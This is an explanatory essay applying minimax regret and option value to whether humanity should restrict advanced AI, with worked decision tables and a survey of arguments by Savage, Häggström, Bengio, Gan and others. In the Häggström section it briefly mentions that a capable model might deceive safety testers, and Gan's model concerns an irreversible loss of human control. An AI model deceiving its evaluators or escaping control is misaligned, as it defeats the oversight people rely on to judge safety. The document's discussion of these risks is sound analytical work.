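# Minimax regret as an argument for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI

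## What is minimax regret, and how does it differ from other decision rules?

Minimax regret is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty without using probabilities. For each option, the chooser works out the most it could fall short of the best option available, then picks the option for which that figure is smallest. The rule dates from the early 1950s, when statisticians were looking for principled ways to act on incomplete evidence. Economists now apply it to medical treatment and public policy.

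Minimax regret also yields an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear that very capable AI systems could cause human extinction, and there is no agreed method for estimating how likely that is. Minimax regret seems to suit this case because it doesn't require probabilities. It also appears to favour caution, because failing to prevent an avoidable extinction looks like a larger mistake than any other. Most writers who urge caution about AI appeal to the worst possible outcome or to precaution in general. Those arguments differ from one based on regret, as a small example shows.

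### Options, states and values

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, starts from a table. Each row is an option open to the chooser, and each column is a state of the world, meaning a way things might be that the chooser does not control. Each cell holds a number for how good the result of that option would be in that state.

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, sets such a problem in a kitchen. Five good eggs are already in the bowl for an omelet. A sixth egg, still whole, may be rotten. The cook can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. A rotten egg in the bowl ruins all the others. The saucer prevents that but needs washing afterwards. Savage described these results in words only. Suppose each egg in the finished omelet is worth 1 and washing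 the saucer costs 0.5:

| Option | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 6 | 0 |
| Break into saucer | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Throw away | 5 | 5 |

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) write w(c, s) for the value of option c in state s, and use this notation to set out the main decision rules in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Their paper is about whether AI will outdo people at drawing conclusions from incomplete data. They mention extinction only as something some commentators warn of, and they do not apply minimax regret to it.

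A first step is to remove dominated options. Option d dominates option c if w(d, s) is at least as large as w(c, s) in every state and larger in at least one. A cook who breaks the egg into the saucer and then discards it regardless gets 4.5 whether the egg is good or rotten. Using the egg if it proves good gives the same result with a rotten egg and a better one with a good egg, so it dominates discarding the egg regardless. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that a chooser should drop dominated options when they can be found without effort or expense.

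None of the three options in the table dominates another, though, and most real decisions are like that. Dominitz and Manski hold that in such cases there are "reasonable" ways to proceed but no single best one.

### How the rules choose

Expected value is the most familiar of them. The chooser multiplies each value by the probability of its state, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the largest total. If the egg has a 5% chance of being rotten, breaking it into the bowl has an expected value of 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 5.7, compared with 5.45 for the saucer and 5 for throwing the egg away, so the cook breaks it into the bowl. If the chance is between 10% and 50%, the saucer is best, and above 50%, throwing the egg away is best.

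Maximin selects the option whose worst value, the minimum over s of w(c, s), is highest. The worst values in the three rows are 0, 4.5 and 5, so the cook throws the egg away. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so the cook would do the same if only one egg in a million were rotten, as long as the rotten column stayed in the table.

Minimax regret begins with a subtraction. The regret of option c in state s is

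regret(c, s) = [max over d of w(d, s)] − w(c, s),

where d runs over all the available options, including c itself. This is the gap between what the chooser gets and what the best choice for that state would have brought. The rule then selects the option c that minimises the maximum of regret(c, s) over all states s. With a good egg the best available value is 6, and with a rotten egg it is 5. Subtracting each cell from the best in its column gives:

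| Option | Regret if good | Regret if rotten | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Break into saucer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Throw away | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The cook chooses the saucer, which is never the best option in hindsight but is always close to it. In *Great Expectations. Part II*, the computer scientists Chu and Halpern interpret regret as what someone could gain by switching options after learning the true state. The last column shows the most the cook could gain this way, which is 0.5 for the saucer and 5 for the bowl. Chu and Halpern also note that expected value, maximin and minimax regret in general recommend different things, as they do here.

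Maximin and minimax regret both guard against a worst case without using probabilities. Maximin compares raw values across states, while minimax regret first subtracts each value from the best one attainable in the same state. A state that is bad whatever anyone does therefore weighs heavily in maximin but may hardly affect minimax regret. The two rules are guaranteed to agree only if the best attainable value is the same in every state. Regret is then a constant minus the raw value, so the option with the highest minimum value also has the lowest maximum regret.

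Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. Minimax regret also requires a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, because regret is a difference in value. And since regret is measured against the best available option in each scenario, adding an option can change which option the rule recommends, even if nobody chooses the new one.

All of these rules take the list of states, the state set, as given. Suppose the cook trusts the egg carton and leaves the rotten column out. The bowl then dominates the other options, so every rule selects it. Dominitz and Manski stress that the chosen action can vary markedly with the state set, and that abstract decision theory has included no guidance on how to draw one up. They warn that a set that is too small assumes certainty the evidence does not support and makes some options look dominated when they are not, while one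 that is too large throws away credible information. The second error is especially serious for maximin and minimax regret, because a single absurd scenario may determine the choice, whereas expected value can give that scenario a tiny weight.

### Why anyone wanted a rule without probabilities

Economists speak of risk when a chooser does not know what will happen but does know the odds, like a gambler at a fair roulette wheel. When the chooser can list the possible states but has no probabilities for them, they call it Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. It is also called "deep uncertainty" or "ambiguity."

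In the 1940s this was a pressing problem for statisticians, most of whom took probability to mean frequency in a long run of repetitions, such as coin tosses. On that view, a one-off historical question has no probability. Savage's example was whether internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Someone who held this view could not calculate the expected value of a choice that depended on such a question, but might still have to decide whether to place a bet or build a factory.

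Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, proposed that a statistician keep the largest expected loss as small as possible. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, a history of the period, traces the idea from a 1939 paper to Wald's 1950 book. Wald treated a statistical problem as a choice of what to do, whereas earlier statisticians had mostly asked what to conclude. Borrowing from game theory, he compared the problem to a game against Nature, which picks the state. He conceded that Nature can hardly wish anyone harm, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for a statistician who does not know Nature's choice to act as if it did. He claimed only that the rule was a reasonable solution where probabilities for the states do not exist or the statistician does not know them.

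Savage reviewed Wald's book in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) and changed the rule's definition of loss. Wald's loss was value with the sign reversed, which makes the rule equivalent to maximin. Savage defined loss as the shortfall from the best value the chooser could have achieved in the given state. He claimed little originality for this, because in the problems Wald regarded as typical, the best attainable value is zero in every state, so the two measures coincide.

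Savage kept the word "loss" for this quantity and objected to "regret" because it was charged with emotion and might suggest that the chooser always finds out about the mistake. His objection is fair, since regret in this rule is a calculated shortfall that nobody has to feel. According to the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), the name seems to have come from the mathematician John Milnor in 1951.

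The change mattered most where evidence was available, as Savage showed with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder costs 1 in either case. Using the old one brings a benefit of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is not. Under maximin, the owner should buy, since the worst outcome is then −1 rather than −10. Minimax regret at first gives the same answer, because the largest regret from buying is 2, if the old ladder was sound, while the largest regret from using the old one is 9, if it was defective.

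Suppose the owner can run a free test that gives the right answer 95% of the time (a figure added here for illustration), and uses the ladder only if it passes. If the ladder is defective, this plan has an expected value of 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45. That is worse than the −1 from throwing the ladder away, so under maximin the owner still throws it away, and would do so with any imperfect test. The plan's expected regret is 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound. Both are far below 2, the maximum regret from throwing the ladder away, so under minimax regret the owner runs the test and acts on the result. Savage thought it absurd for a rule to make evidence useless. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) raises the same objection to using maximin to choose medical treatments from randomised trials, because a planner who follows it ignores the trial data, whatever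 the results.

### What Savage himself recommended

According to Giocoli, Savage's 1951 review reserved minimax regret for groups that must act together although their members disagree about the probabilities. Savage never offered it as the correct way for an individual to decide. By 1949 he was already drawn to personal probability, the view that a probability expresses how confident a particular person is in a proposition. Anyone with such degrees of confidence can compute expected values even for one-off events, so they don't need a substitute rule. In a group, regret is what each member believes the group gives up by not taking that member's preferred option. Minimax regret is then a compromise under which "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible".

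Savage kept the group version in his 1954 book and listed its faults. The number of people who hold an opinion does not affect the result, which he called flagrantly undemocratic, and members might misstate their beliefs to sway the decision in their favor.

The book is blunter about the individual version, stating that a categorical defence of it is out of the question. In one example, a person is offered an even-money bet of five dollars that the combustion engine will be obsolete by 1970. Accepting and losing carries a regret of $5, and so does refusing a bet that would have won. If the person may randomise, as Wald and Savage allowed, deciding by a fair coin toss lowers the expected regret to $2.50 whether or not the engine becomes obsolete, so the rule recommends the toss. Yet Savage expected any sensible reader in 1954 to bet against obsolescence.

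Savage described circumstances in which he would follow the rule. The smallest achievable maximum regret should be quite small compared with what serious alternatives could lose in states that common sense does not find nearly incredible. A person could then answer a critic who claims to know better by pointing out that the largest possible loss from the choice is tolerable, and that nobody can promise the same for the alternative. The condition fails if even the most cautious option might mean forgoing something enormous, or if the state in which the alternatives would lose so much is barely believable. Elsewhere in the book, Savage called the rule "at best a rule of thumb".

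So Savage's view became more explicit between 1951 and 1954 but did not reverse. He turned against minimax later. Giocoli quotes him as calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure" in 1961, and in the preface to the 1972 edition Savage listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the frequency school.

Other theorists developed the rule further. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) credits Jörg Stoye with a set of eight axioms that only minimax regret satisfies, which gives it a formal foundation like the one Savage had built for expected value. Researchers also use the rule today. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews econometric work on policy choice in which researchers routinely look for study designs with the smallest worst-case regret. In medicine, *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research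 for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that treatment rules should be judged by regret, because a rule with small maximum regret is close to the best in every state.

### Extinction as a limiting case

Ordinary applications of minimax regret concern losses that people survive, such as a spoiled breakfast or an inferior drug. If the values in the table instead measure how well humanity's future goes, with extinction lowest at 0, then an option that ends in extinction has the largest possible regret in that state, equal to the full value of the best alternative. For example, if the best attainable future is worth 100 and a lasting but poorer one is worth 60, choosing the poorer one has a regret of 40, while an option that ends in extinction has a regret of 100.

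This holds only if extinction is the worst outcome and the value of the future is finite. Someone who thinks that some futures, such as permanent mass suffering, are worse than extinction will give them negative values, so extinction will no longer have the lowest value in the table. If the table contains infinite values, the subtraction can become undefined, and two options that both risk extinction may come out equally bad however much they differ otherwise.

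Regret also includes only losses the chooser could have prevented. Suppose a large asteroid is heading for Earth. If a deflection mission would have worked, the regret of not launching it is the whole value of the future. If nothing could have stopped the asteroid, the regret is zero, although the outcome is just as terrible.

Some of the usual ways of picturing regret fail when the outcome is extinction. Opocher suggests thinking of worst-case regret as the largest compensation that a policymaker might owe for wrong decisions, while granting that the sum may not be a real quantity. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Nobody would be left to learn of the mistake either, and Savage feared that the word "regret" would mislead people into thinking that someone had to. Regret can still be calculated, because the calculation takes place beforehand and needs only an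 estimate of what the best available choice would have preserved.

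## How does the argument get from regret to reducing AI extinction risk?

The asteroid example shows that an extinction creates regret only if someone could have prevented it. Anyone who wants to argue from regret to restrictions on AI therefore has to claim more than that AI could kill everyone. The full argument has six premises:

1. Humanity can either proceed with building advanced AI or restrict it. (Factual)
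2. Nobody can credibly rule out that advanced AI is safe, or that it is dangerous, meaning that proceeding would end in human extinction. (Factual)
3. If advanced AI is dangerous, restricting it would prevent the extinction. (Factual)
4. Nobody can credibly say how probable it is that advanced AI is dangerous. (Factual)
5. Extinction would be a finite loss, more than twice as large as the benefit that restricting AI would give up. (Value)
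6. When people cannot assign credible probabilities to the states, they should choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. (Rational choice)

Therefore, humanity should restrict advanced AI.

The labels oversimplify a little. How bad extinction would be is a question of value, but comparing it with AI's benefits also requires predicting what AI would achieve. Whether anyone can give a credible probability of danger depends partly on what a probability is. For Savage it was a person's degree of confidence, so anyone could supply one. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, cites a contrasting example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist asked for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000 could come up with a number, but Elster doubted that anyone would act on it.

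The argument works only if both states are credible. If people knew that AI was safe, proceeding would be the better option under every rule, and if they knew it was dangerous, restricting would be. Dominitz and Manski call such strong beliefs "incredible certitude" when they lack a credible foundation. Someone could also accept that there are no credible probabilities and still reject minimax regret, since maximin doesn't need them either. The premise about rational choice therefore needs its own defence.

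### The basic table

To illustrate the argument with made-up numbers, suppose humanity's prospects without advanced AI have a value of 0, building AI adds 10, and extinction subtracts 100. If AI is dangerous, people benefit from it for a while before it kills them, so building it has a value of 10 − 100 = −90.

| Option | Value if safe | Value if dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
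|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Restricting a safe technology would give up a benefit of 10. Proceeding with a dangerous one would leave humanity 90 worse off than restricting it. Since 10 is less than 90, minimax regret selects restriction. Extinction had a value of 0 in the earlier example and has a negative value here, but this doesn't affect the result because adding the same number to every cell doesn't change any of the regrets.

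Maximin also selects restriction, because the worst value of restricting is 0 and the worst value of proceeding is −90. Maximising expected value selects restriction only if the probability that AI is dangerous, r, is above 10%, because proceeding has an expected value of 10 − 100r and restricting has a value of 0. Minimax regret selects restriction whatever r is. In any table with two options and two states, minimax regret selects the same option as maximising expected value with each state given a probability of 50%.

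Wald and Savage allowed the chooser to randomise, which complicates the argument. Suppose humanity held a lottery with a 10% chance of proceeding and a 90% chance of restricting. The expected regret would be 0.9 × 10 = 9 if AI is safe and 0.1 × 90 = 9 if it is dangerous. Restricting outright has a maximum regret of 10, so the lottery is the option that minimises maximum regret. Few people would want governments to decide by lottery when human extinction is at stake. The argument for restriction therefore depends on the assumption that humanity must pick one of the two options without randomising.

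### What if humanity is doomed anyway?

Maximin and minimax regret part ways once the table includes a hopeless state. Suppose an asteroid that nobody can deflect may be on its way. If it is, humanity dies out whether or not it restricts AI, but if it proceeds, people at least enjoy AI's benefits first. Proceeding is then worth −90 and restricting is worth −100:

| Option | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Doomed whatever we do | Worst value | Largest regret |
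|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −90 | −90 | −90 | 90 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 10 |

Under maximin, humanity should now proceed, because −90 is better than −100, even though the danger from AI hasn't changed. Under minimax regret, humanity should still restrict. The best attainable value in the doomed state is −90, so restricting has a regret of 10 there and proceeding has a regret of 0. The largest regrets are still 10 for restricting and 90 for proceeding.

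The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a general objection to maximin in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Humanity can never reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so the decision table always includes a state in which extinction happens whatever people do. Under maximin, people should therefore do whatever would be best if the end were near. Bostrom wrote that this would mean we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow, which he found implausible.

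The reversal depends on people benefiting from AI before extinction. If they got nothing, both options would be worth −100 in the doomed state and maximin would not favour either. Even so, anyone who uses maximin to argue for restricting AI has to leave doomed states out of the table, while someone who argues from regret can include them.

### Restrictions that only lower the risk

Real restrictions would probably not remove the danger completely. Suppose that if AI is dangerous, the probability of extinction is p if humanity proceeds and a lower figure, q, if it restricts. Let L be the loss from extinction and B the benefit that restriction gives up. Averaging over what might happen within each state gives these values:

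| Option | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | B | B − pL |
| Restrict | 0 | −qL |

If AI is safe, the regret of restricting is B. If AI is dangerous, restricting is better than proceeding by −qL − (B − pL), which simplifies to (p − q)L − B. When this is positive, it is the regret of proceeding. The rule selects restriction when the regret of proceeding is the larger of the two:

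(p − q)L − B > B, or equivalently (p − q)L > 2B.

The left side of the final inequality is the expected loss that restriction would prevent if AI is dangerous. The right side is 2B because people who restrict a safe AI lose B, and people who proceed with a dangerous one still gain B, which offsets part of their expected loss. If people who proceed with a dangerous AI gain B only if they survive, the threshold falls from 2B to (2 − p)B.

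With L = 100 and B = 10, restriction has to cut the probability of extinction by more than 20 percentage points:

| Probability of extinction if AI is dangerous | Largest regret of proceeding | Largest regret of restricting | Selected option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 60% to 30% | 20 | 10 | Restrict |
| Falls from 95% to 80% | 5 | 10 | Proceed |
| Falls from 8% to 3% | 0 | 10 | Proceed |

The choice here depends on how much restriction cuts the risk, not on how high the risk is. If AI were known to be dangerous, a cut from 95% to 80% would be worth making, since it would prevent an expected loss of 15 and forfeit 10. But that advantage of 5 is smaller than the 10 that restriction would forfeit if AI is safe, so the rule selects proceeding. A cut from 8% to 3% prevents an expected loss of only 5, so it isn't worth making even if AI is dangerous.

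These results depend heavily on L. If extinction is 100 times as bad as losing AI's benefits, rather than 10 times, a cut of just over two percentage points is enough. People who count the lost benefits of a long future will use an even larger L.

This version of the argument still uses probabilities, namely p and q. The chooser needn't estimate how likely AI is to be dangerous, but must estimate how much restriction would reduce the risk if AI is dangerous. Someone who can't estimate that either could list several dangerous states, each with a different reduction in risk. The largest regret of proceeding would then come from the state in which restriction reduces risk most. The regret of restricting would never exceed B, provided that restriction never makes extinction more likely. The rule would therefore select restriction if restriction reduced risk enough in one credible state, even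 if it achieved little in all the others.

### Regret and the probability of extinction

Minimizing the largest possible regret does not always require making extinction as improbable as possible, as a third option shows. Suppose that safety rules would reduce AI's benefit from 10 units to 8 and, if AI is dangerous, reduce the probability of extinction from 100% to 5%. The rules are worth 8 if AI is safe and 8 − 0.05 × 100 = 3 if it is dangerous. A complete ban is worth 0 in both cases, as before.

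| Option | Value if safe | Value if dangerous | Largest regret | Probability of extinction if dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −90 | 93 | 100% |
| Safety rules | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5% |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Minimax regret selects the safety rules. Someone who wanted only to minimise the probability of extinction would choose the ban, even if the safety rules left a risk of only one in a billion, because they would give no weight to the benefits of AI. A regret calculation includes those benefits in full.

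Minimising the probability of extinction can also require knowing how likely different states of the world are, which the argument assumes nobody knows. Suppose that AI might kill everyone but might also prevent another catastrophe that would. Restricting AI would then raise the risk of extinction in one state and lower it in another, so the chooser would need to know the probability of each state to find the option with the lowest overall risk.

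Bostrom has defended something close to minimising the probability of extinction. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, a category that includes extinction and any permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which challenges an exclusive focus on such risks, quotes an earlier paper in which Bostrom called reducing them "priority number one, two, three and four" for people who are neutral about risk and want the greatest total welfare. Such people would consider L enormously larger than B. In the choice between proceeding and restricting, the cut in risk that minimax regret requires, 2B/L, is then almost zero, so minimax regret is nearly equivalent to minimising the probability of extinction. The two rules can lead to different choices for anyone who thinks that the benefits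 of AI are a substantial fraction of what extinction would destroy.

### Who argues in this spirit?

No one seems to have published the whole argument in terms of minimax regret, but several writers compare how bad the two mistakes would be. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, for example, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi passenger travelling with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would decline, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car.

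Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the company's GPT-5 model. He thinks three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has: there are no reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and Altman has not asked the rest of humanity for permission. The larger stakes could also count in favor of release, however. Häggström grants that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, and a regret calculation depends on the ratio of loss to benefit.

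The taxi case fits minimax regret well, since declining a safe jump wastes five minutes and accepting a fatal one kills four people. But Häggström would accept a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing everyone, which is far below the risk of crossing a street. Minimax regret would rule out even that, as long as a fatal crash was counted as a possible outcome. Häggström therefore needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable probabilities. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this threshold a person's "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström doesn't give his own figure but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts at 10% or more.

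He is also wary of relying on expected value. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that figure serious weight but won't call a release impermissible on that basis alone, because decision theorists still dispute calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Instead, he thinks developers should have to show before release that the risk is small. In his view, current safety tests cannot show this, since testers can't cover every situation and a capable model might deceive them. He adds that limiting the risk of each release is not enough, because if each one carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

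In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Bengio argues that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI more capable than humans would behave as its developers intend, and that nobody has shown that such an AI would be harmless. Given that uncertainty and the scale of the possible harm, he writes that decision theory "leads to the precautionary principle".

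Whether the argument supports reducing AI extinction risk depends on the decision rule and the numbers. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability of AI causing extinction-level harm. He uses the figure to reject comparisons with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. A 5% risk isn't tiny, and he sees no need to treat the loss as infinite. If AI has a 5% chance of being dangerous and restriction would remove the danger, expected value favours restriction only when extinction is more than 20 times as bad as losing AI's benefits. Minimax regret favours it when extinction is more than twice as bad. Many people would accept either ratio, but the two rules support restriction for different reasons.

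Bengio also gives a reason to think that restriction sacrifices less than its critics claim. Slowing down might delay a cure for cancer somewhat, and researchers could use that time to learn to control the risks. On this view, B is the loss from a delay rather than the whole value of advanced AI, which makes the 2B threshold easier to meet.

He is less confident that humanity can choose in the way the first premise assumes. If countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, he writes, they could agree to avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing uncontrolled AI. But they have separate interests and are racing one another. If only one government restricts AI, it may give up the benefits without removing the danger.

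The same difficulty appears in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which considers whether heads of government should sign a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. The paper lists the consequences of each error: mistakenly refusing to sign leads to extinction, while mistakenly halting means forgoing economic, scientific, medical and military benefits, and perhaps falling behind countries that do not comply. The list is close to a regret table in words, except that the risk of falling behind other countries would not arise if humanity chose as a single agent.

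Other advocates of restriction use different reasoning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues from probability that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate worldwide enforcement. Tokson, writing in Lawfare, makes a maximin case for early regulation. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, invoke the precautionary principle, though they also want regulators to revise the rules as evidence arrives.

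### Explicit uses of minimax regret

The economist Gan (2026) applies minimax regret to a narrower question about AI catastrophe in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Gan models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. In the main scenario, going at full speed carries a 75% probability of an irreversible loss of human control. This figure is based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not estimated from data.

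A regulator in the model tries to lower that probability while limiting both the services customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. Taking computing power from customers and spending it on safety research early reduces the probability from 75% to 51%. If the full-speed probability is 25% instead, it falls to 14%.

Gan uses minimax regret because the regulator may have to fix the shares of computing power before knowing how safety research works. For each possibility, Gan compares a fixed rule with the best rule for a regulator who already knew the answer. Regret is how many percentage points higher the probability of catastrophe is under the fixed rule. Gan finds that committing early raises this probability only slightly, unless safety research also makes AI more capable.

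This model treats the benefits of AI as limits on what the regulator may take from customers and how long it may delay development, not as part of regret. The regulator has already decided to reduce the risk and is choosing the best way to do it, so the result cannot settle whether humanity should proceed with AI or restrict it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has even less to do with that choice. It treats minimax regret as a method for training AI systems, and the "policy" this method selects is a system's way of behaving rather than a law.

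Work on worst-case guarantees is closer to maximin than to minimax regret. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo look for limits on a dangerous technology that hold up however a company learns about the technology's risks. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. Both promises must hold for every level of safety-research productivity that the regulator cannot rule out.

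In Gan's scenario, the final model would exceed the ceiling about 57 times over without new safety knowledge. The regulator has 30 months, and acquiring enough knowledge would take at least 17.2 months at the assumed productivity, even if all computing power went to safety research. If productivity is below 57% of that level, no policy can keep both promises. A regulator who cannot rule out productivity that low cannot guarantee that both will be kept, much as maximin gives no useful guidance when humanity might be doomed. Minimax regret could still rank the available policies, because it would compare each one with the best achievable result at that productivity.

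## Why does it matter that extinction is irreversible?

People who urge caution about AI often describe human extinction as an enormous and irreversible loss. These are separate properties. A long war may do far more harm than the loss of a beetle species, but people can rebuild after a war and can't bring back the beetle. Human extinction has both properties, so it is easy to count one of them twice.

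The regret tables so far cover a single choice, where permanence matters only because it makes the loss larger. Suppose an accident with AI destroys 2 units of value a year. If people repair the damage after 10 years, they lose 20 units, and if repairs take 50 years, they lose 100. If they can never repair it, they lose 2 units in every remaining year of humanity's future. Once the total is in the table, a loss of 100 produces the same regret whether or not people eventually recover, so an extra penalty for permanence would count the same loss twice.

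Extinction also removes later choices, which a table with only one choice cannot show. If people hold off building advanced AI this year, they can still build it next year, but they cannot change course after going extinct. This is a separate reason for caution, but only if people will know more next year than they do now.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out this reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to sacrifice public forests for a ring road around Paris. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they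 are neutral about risk. They overlook that if they keep the forest, they can still cut it down after learning more about its value, but they cannot reverse cutting it down.

This extra value of keeping the forest is called its option value, or more strictly its quasi-option value, since economists also use "option value" for other things. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn by waiting. There is no such benefit from delay if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

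The standard calculation uses expected values, so it needs a probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI is dangerous, using the earlier figures of 10 for AI's benefits and 100 for the loss from extinction. Waiting ten years gives up 2 of the 10 units of benefit, but research during that time may reveal whether AI is dangerous.

| Plan | Value if safe | Value if dangerous | Expected value |
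|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −90 | 5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, build only if safe | 8 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, build anyway | 8 | −92 | 3 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If people had to choose between building now and never building, they would build now. Waiting ten years to learn the truth is better still, because it gives up 1.9 in expected benefits (95% of 2) but avoids 4.5 in expected losses (5% of 90). If people would learn nothing in those ten years, though, they should build now, because they would face the same gamble later with less to gain.

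Waiting can be better than building now even if the research is imperfect. If researchers would never mistake a safe AI for a dangerous one, waiting is better as long as they would detect a dangerous AI more than about 43% of the time.

In the example, the reason to wait depends on extinction being irreversible. Suppose people could switch off a dangerous AI before it did lasting harm. Building now would then be worth 10 if AI is safe and about 0 if it is dangerous, for an expected value of 9.5. Nobody would have a reason to wait, even though the AI would be just as deadly if left running.

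Option value differs from the net gain from waiting. In the example, information raises the value of waiting from 3 to 7.6, so the option value is 4.6, but waiting is only 2.6 better than building now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, argued that the economist Freeman had confused the two. In their model, option value is never negative, but the net gain from waiting can be. If ten years of delay meant losing 6 units instead of 2, waiting for the truth would be worth only 3.8, compared with 5 for building now, so people should build now even though the information would still be useful. Arrow and Fisher had made the same point in 1974, arguing that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, and that people should then weigh those benefits against the costs as usual.

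Few studies have measured option value, and their results vary. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than properly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the implied value of another year of learning was more than 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement.

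### Waiting under minimax regret

The argument for restricting AI assumes that nobody can supply a credible figure like the 5% above. Minimax regret can compare the same plans without it:

| Plan | Largest regret if waiting reveals the truth | Largest regret if waiting teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 90 | 90 |
| Wait, build only if safe | 2 | Not available |
| Wait, build anyway | 92 | 92 |
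| Never build | 10 | 10 |

If waiting reveals whether AI is safe, minimax regret favours waiting, because its largest possible regret is the 2 units lost to delay if AI is safe. If waiting reveals nothing, a temporary pause is pointless under both rules. Expected value then favours building now, while minimax regret favours never building. People who followed minimax regret and adopted a nominally temporary pause would renew it every time it expired, because they would have learned nothing that could change their decision.

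People often won't know whether waiting will teach them anything. They could plan to wait and build AI only if research shows that it is safe. The largest regret of this plan is 10, which arises if AI is safe but research never shows it. Never building also has a largest regret of 10, but the plan dominates never building because the plan does better if research succeeds and no worse if research fails. Someone who discards dominated options and then minimises maximum regret would therefore wait, without having to estimate the chance that research will succeed.

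### Ordinary losses that nobody can undo

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned option value into a principle for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely a possible irreversible harm is should be willing to pay for the ability to prevent it later. The payment is like the price of a financial option, which buys the right to decide once more is known. Sunstein gives catastrophic harms a separate principle, because a harm can be irreversible without being catastrophic.

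He also warns that irreversibility alone proves little, because it is so common. The death of any living creature is irreversible, and every decision is too, in a sense, since nobody can go back and spend the time differently. If irreversibility always called for caution, people could hardly act at all. Regulators therefore have to consider how much would be lost and what they might learn by waiting.

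Precautions can be irreversible too. In the OECD's example of climate policy, a government can't recover money it spends on controls, but if it delays them, it may be unable to reverse the resulting warming. A government can lift a pause on AI, but nobody can bring back people who died in the meantime from diseases that AI would have cured, a loss that Bostrom weighs in a 2026 paper on timing. A country that gives up its technological lead may never regain it. Extinction still differs from these losses because it prevents every later choice, including choices to correct other mistakes.

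### Can people learn without building?

Whether a pause has any option value depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, in which information arrives with time or from separate research, from dependent learning, in which only development produces it. For example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of forest plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more relevant kind in environmental disputes.

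Researchers can study existing AI systems while nobody trains larger ones, but some dangers may appear only in systems more capable than any that exist.

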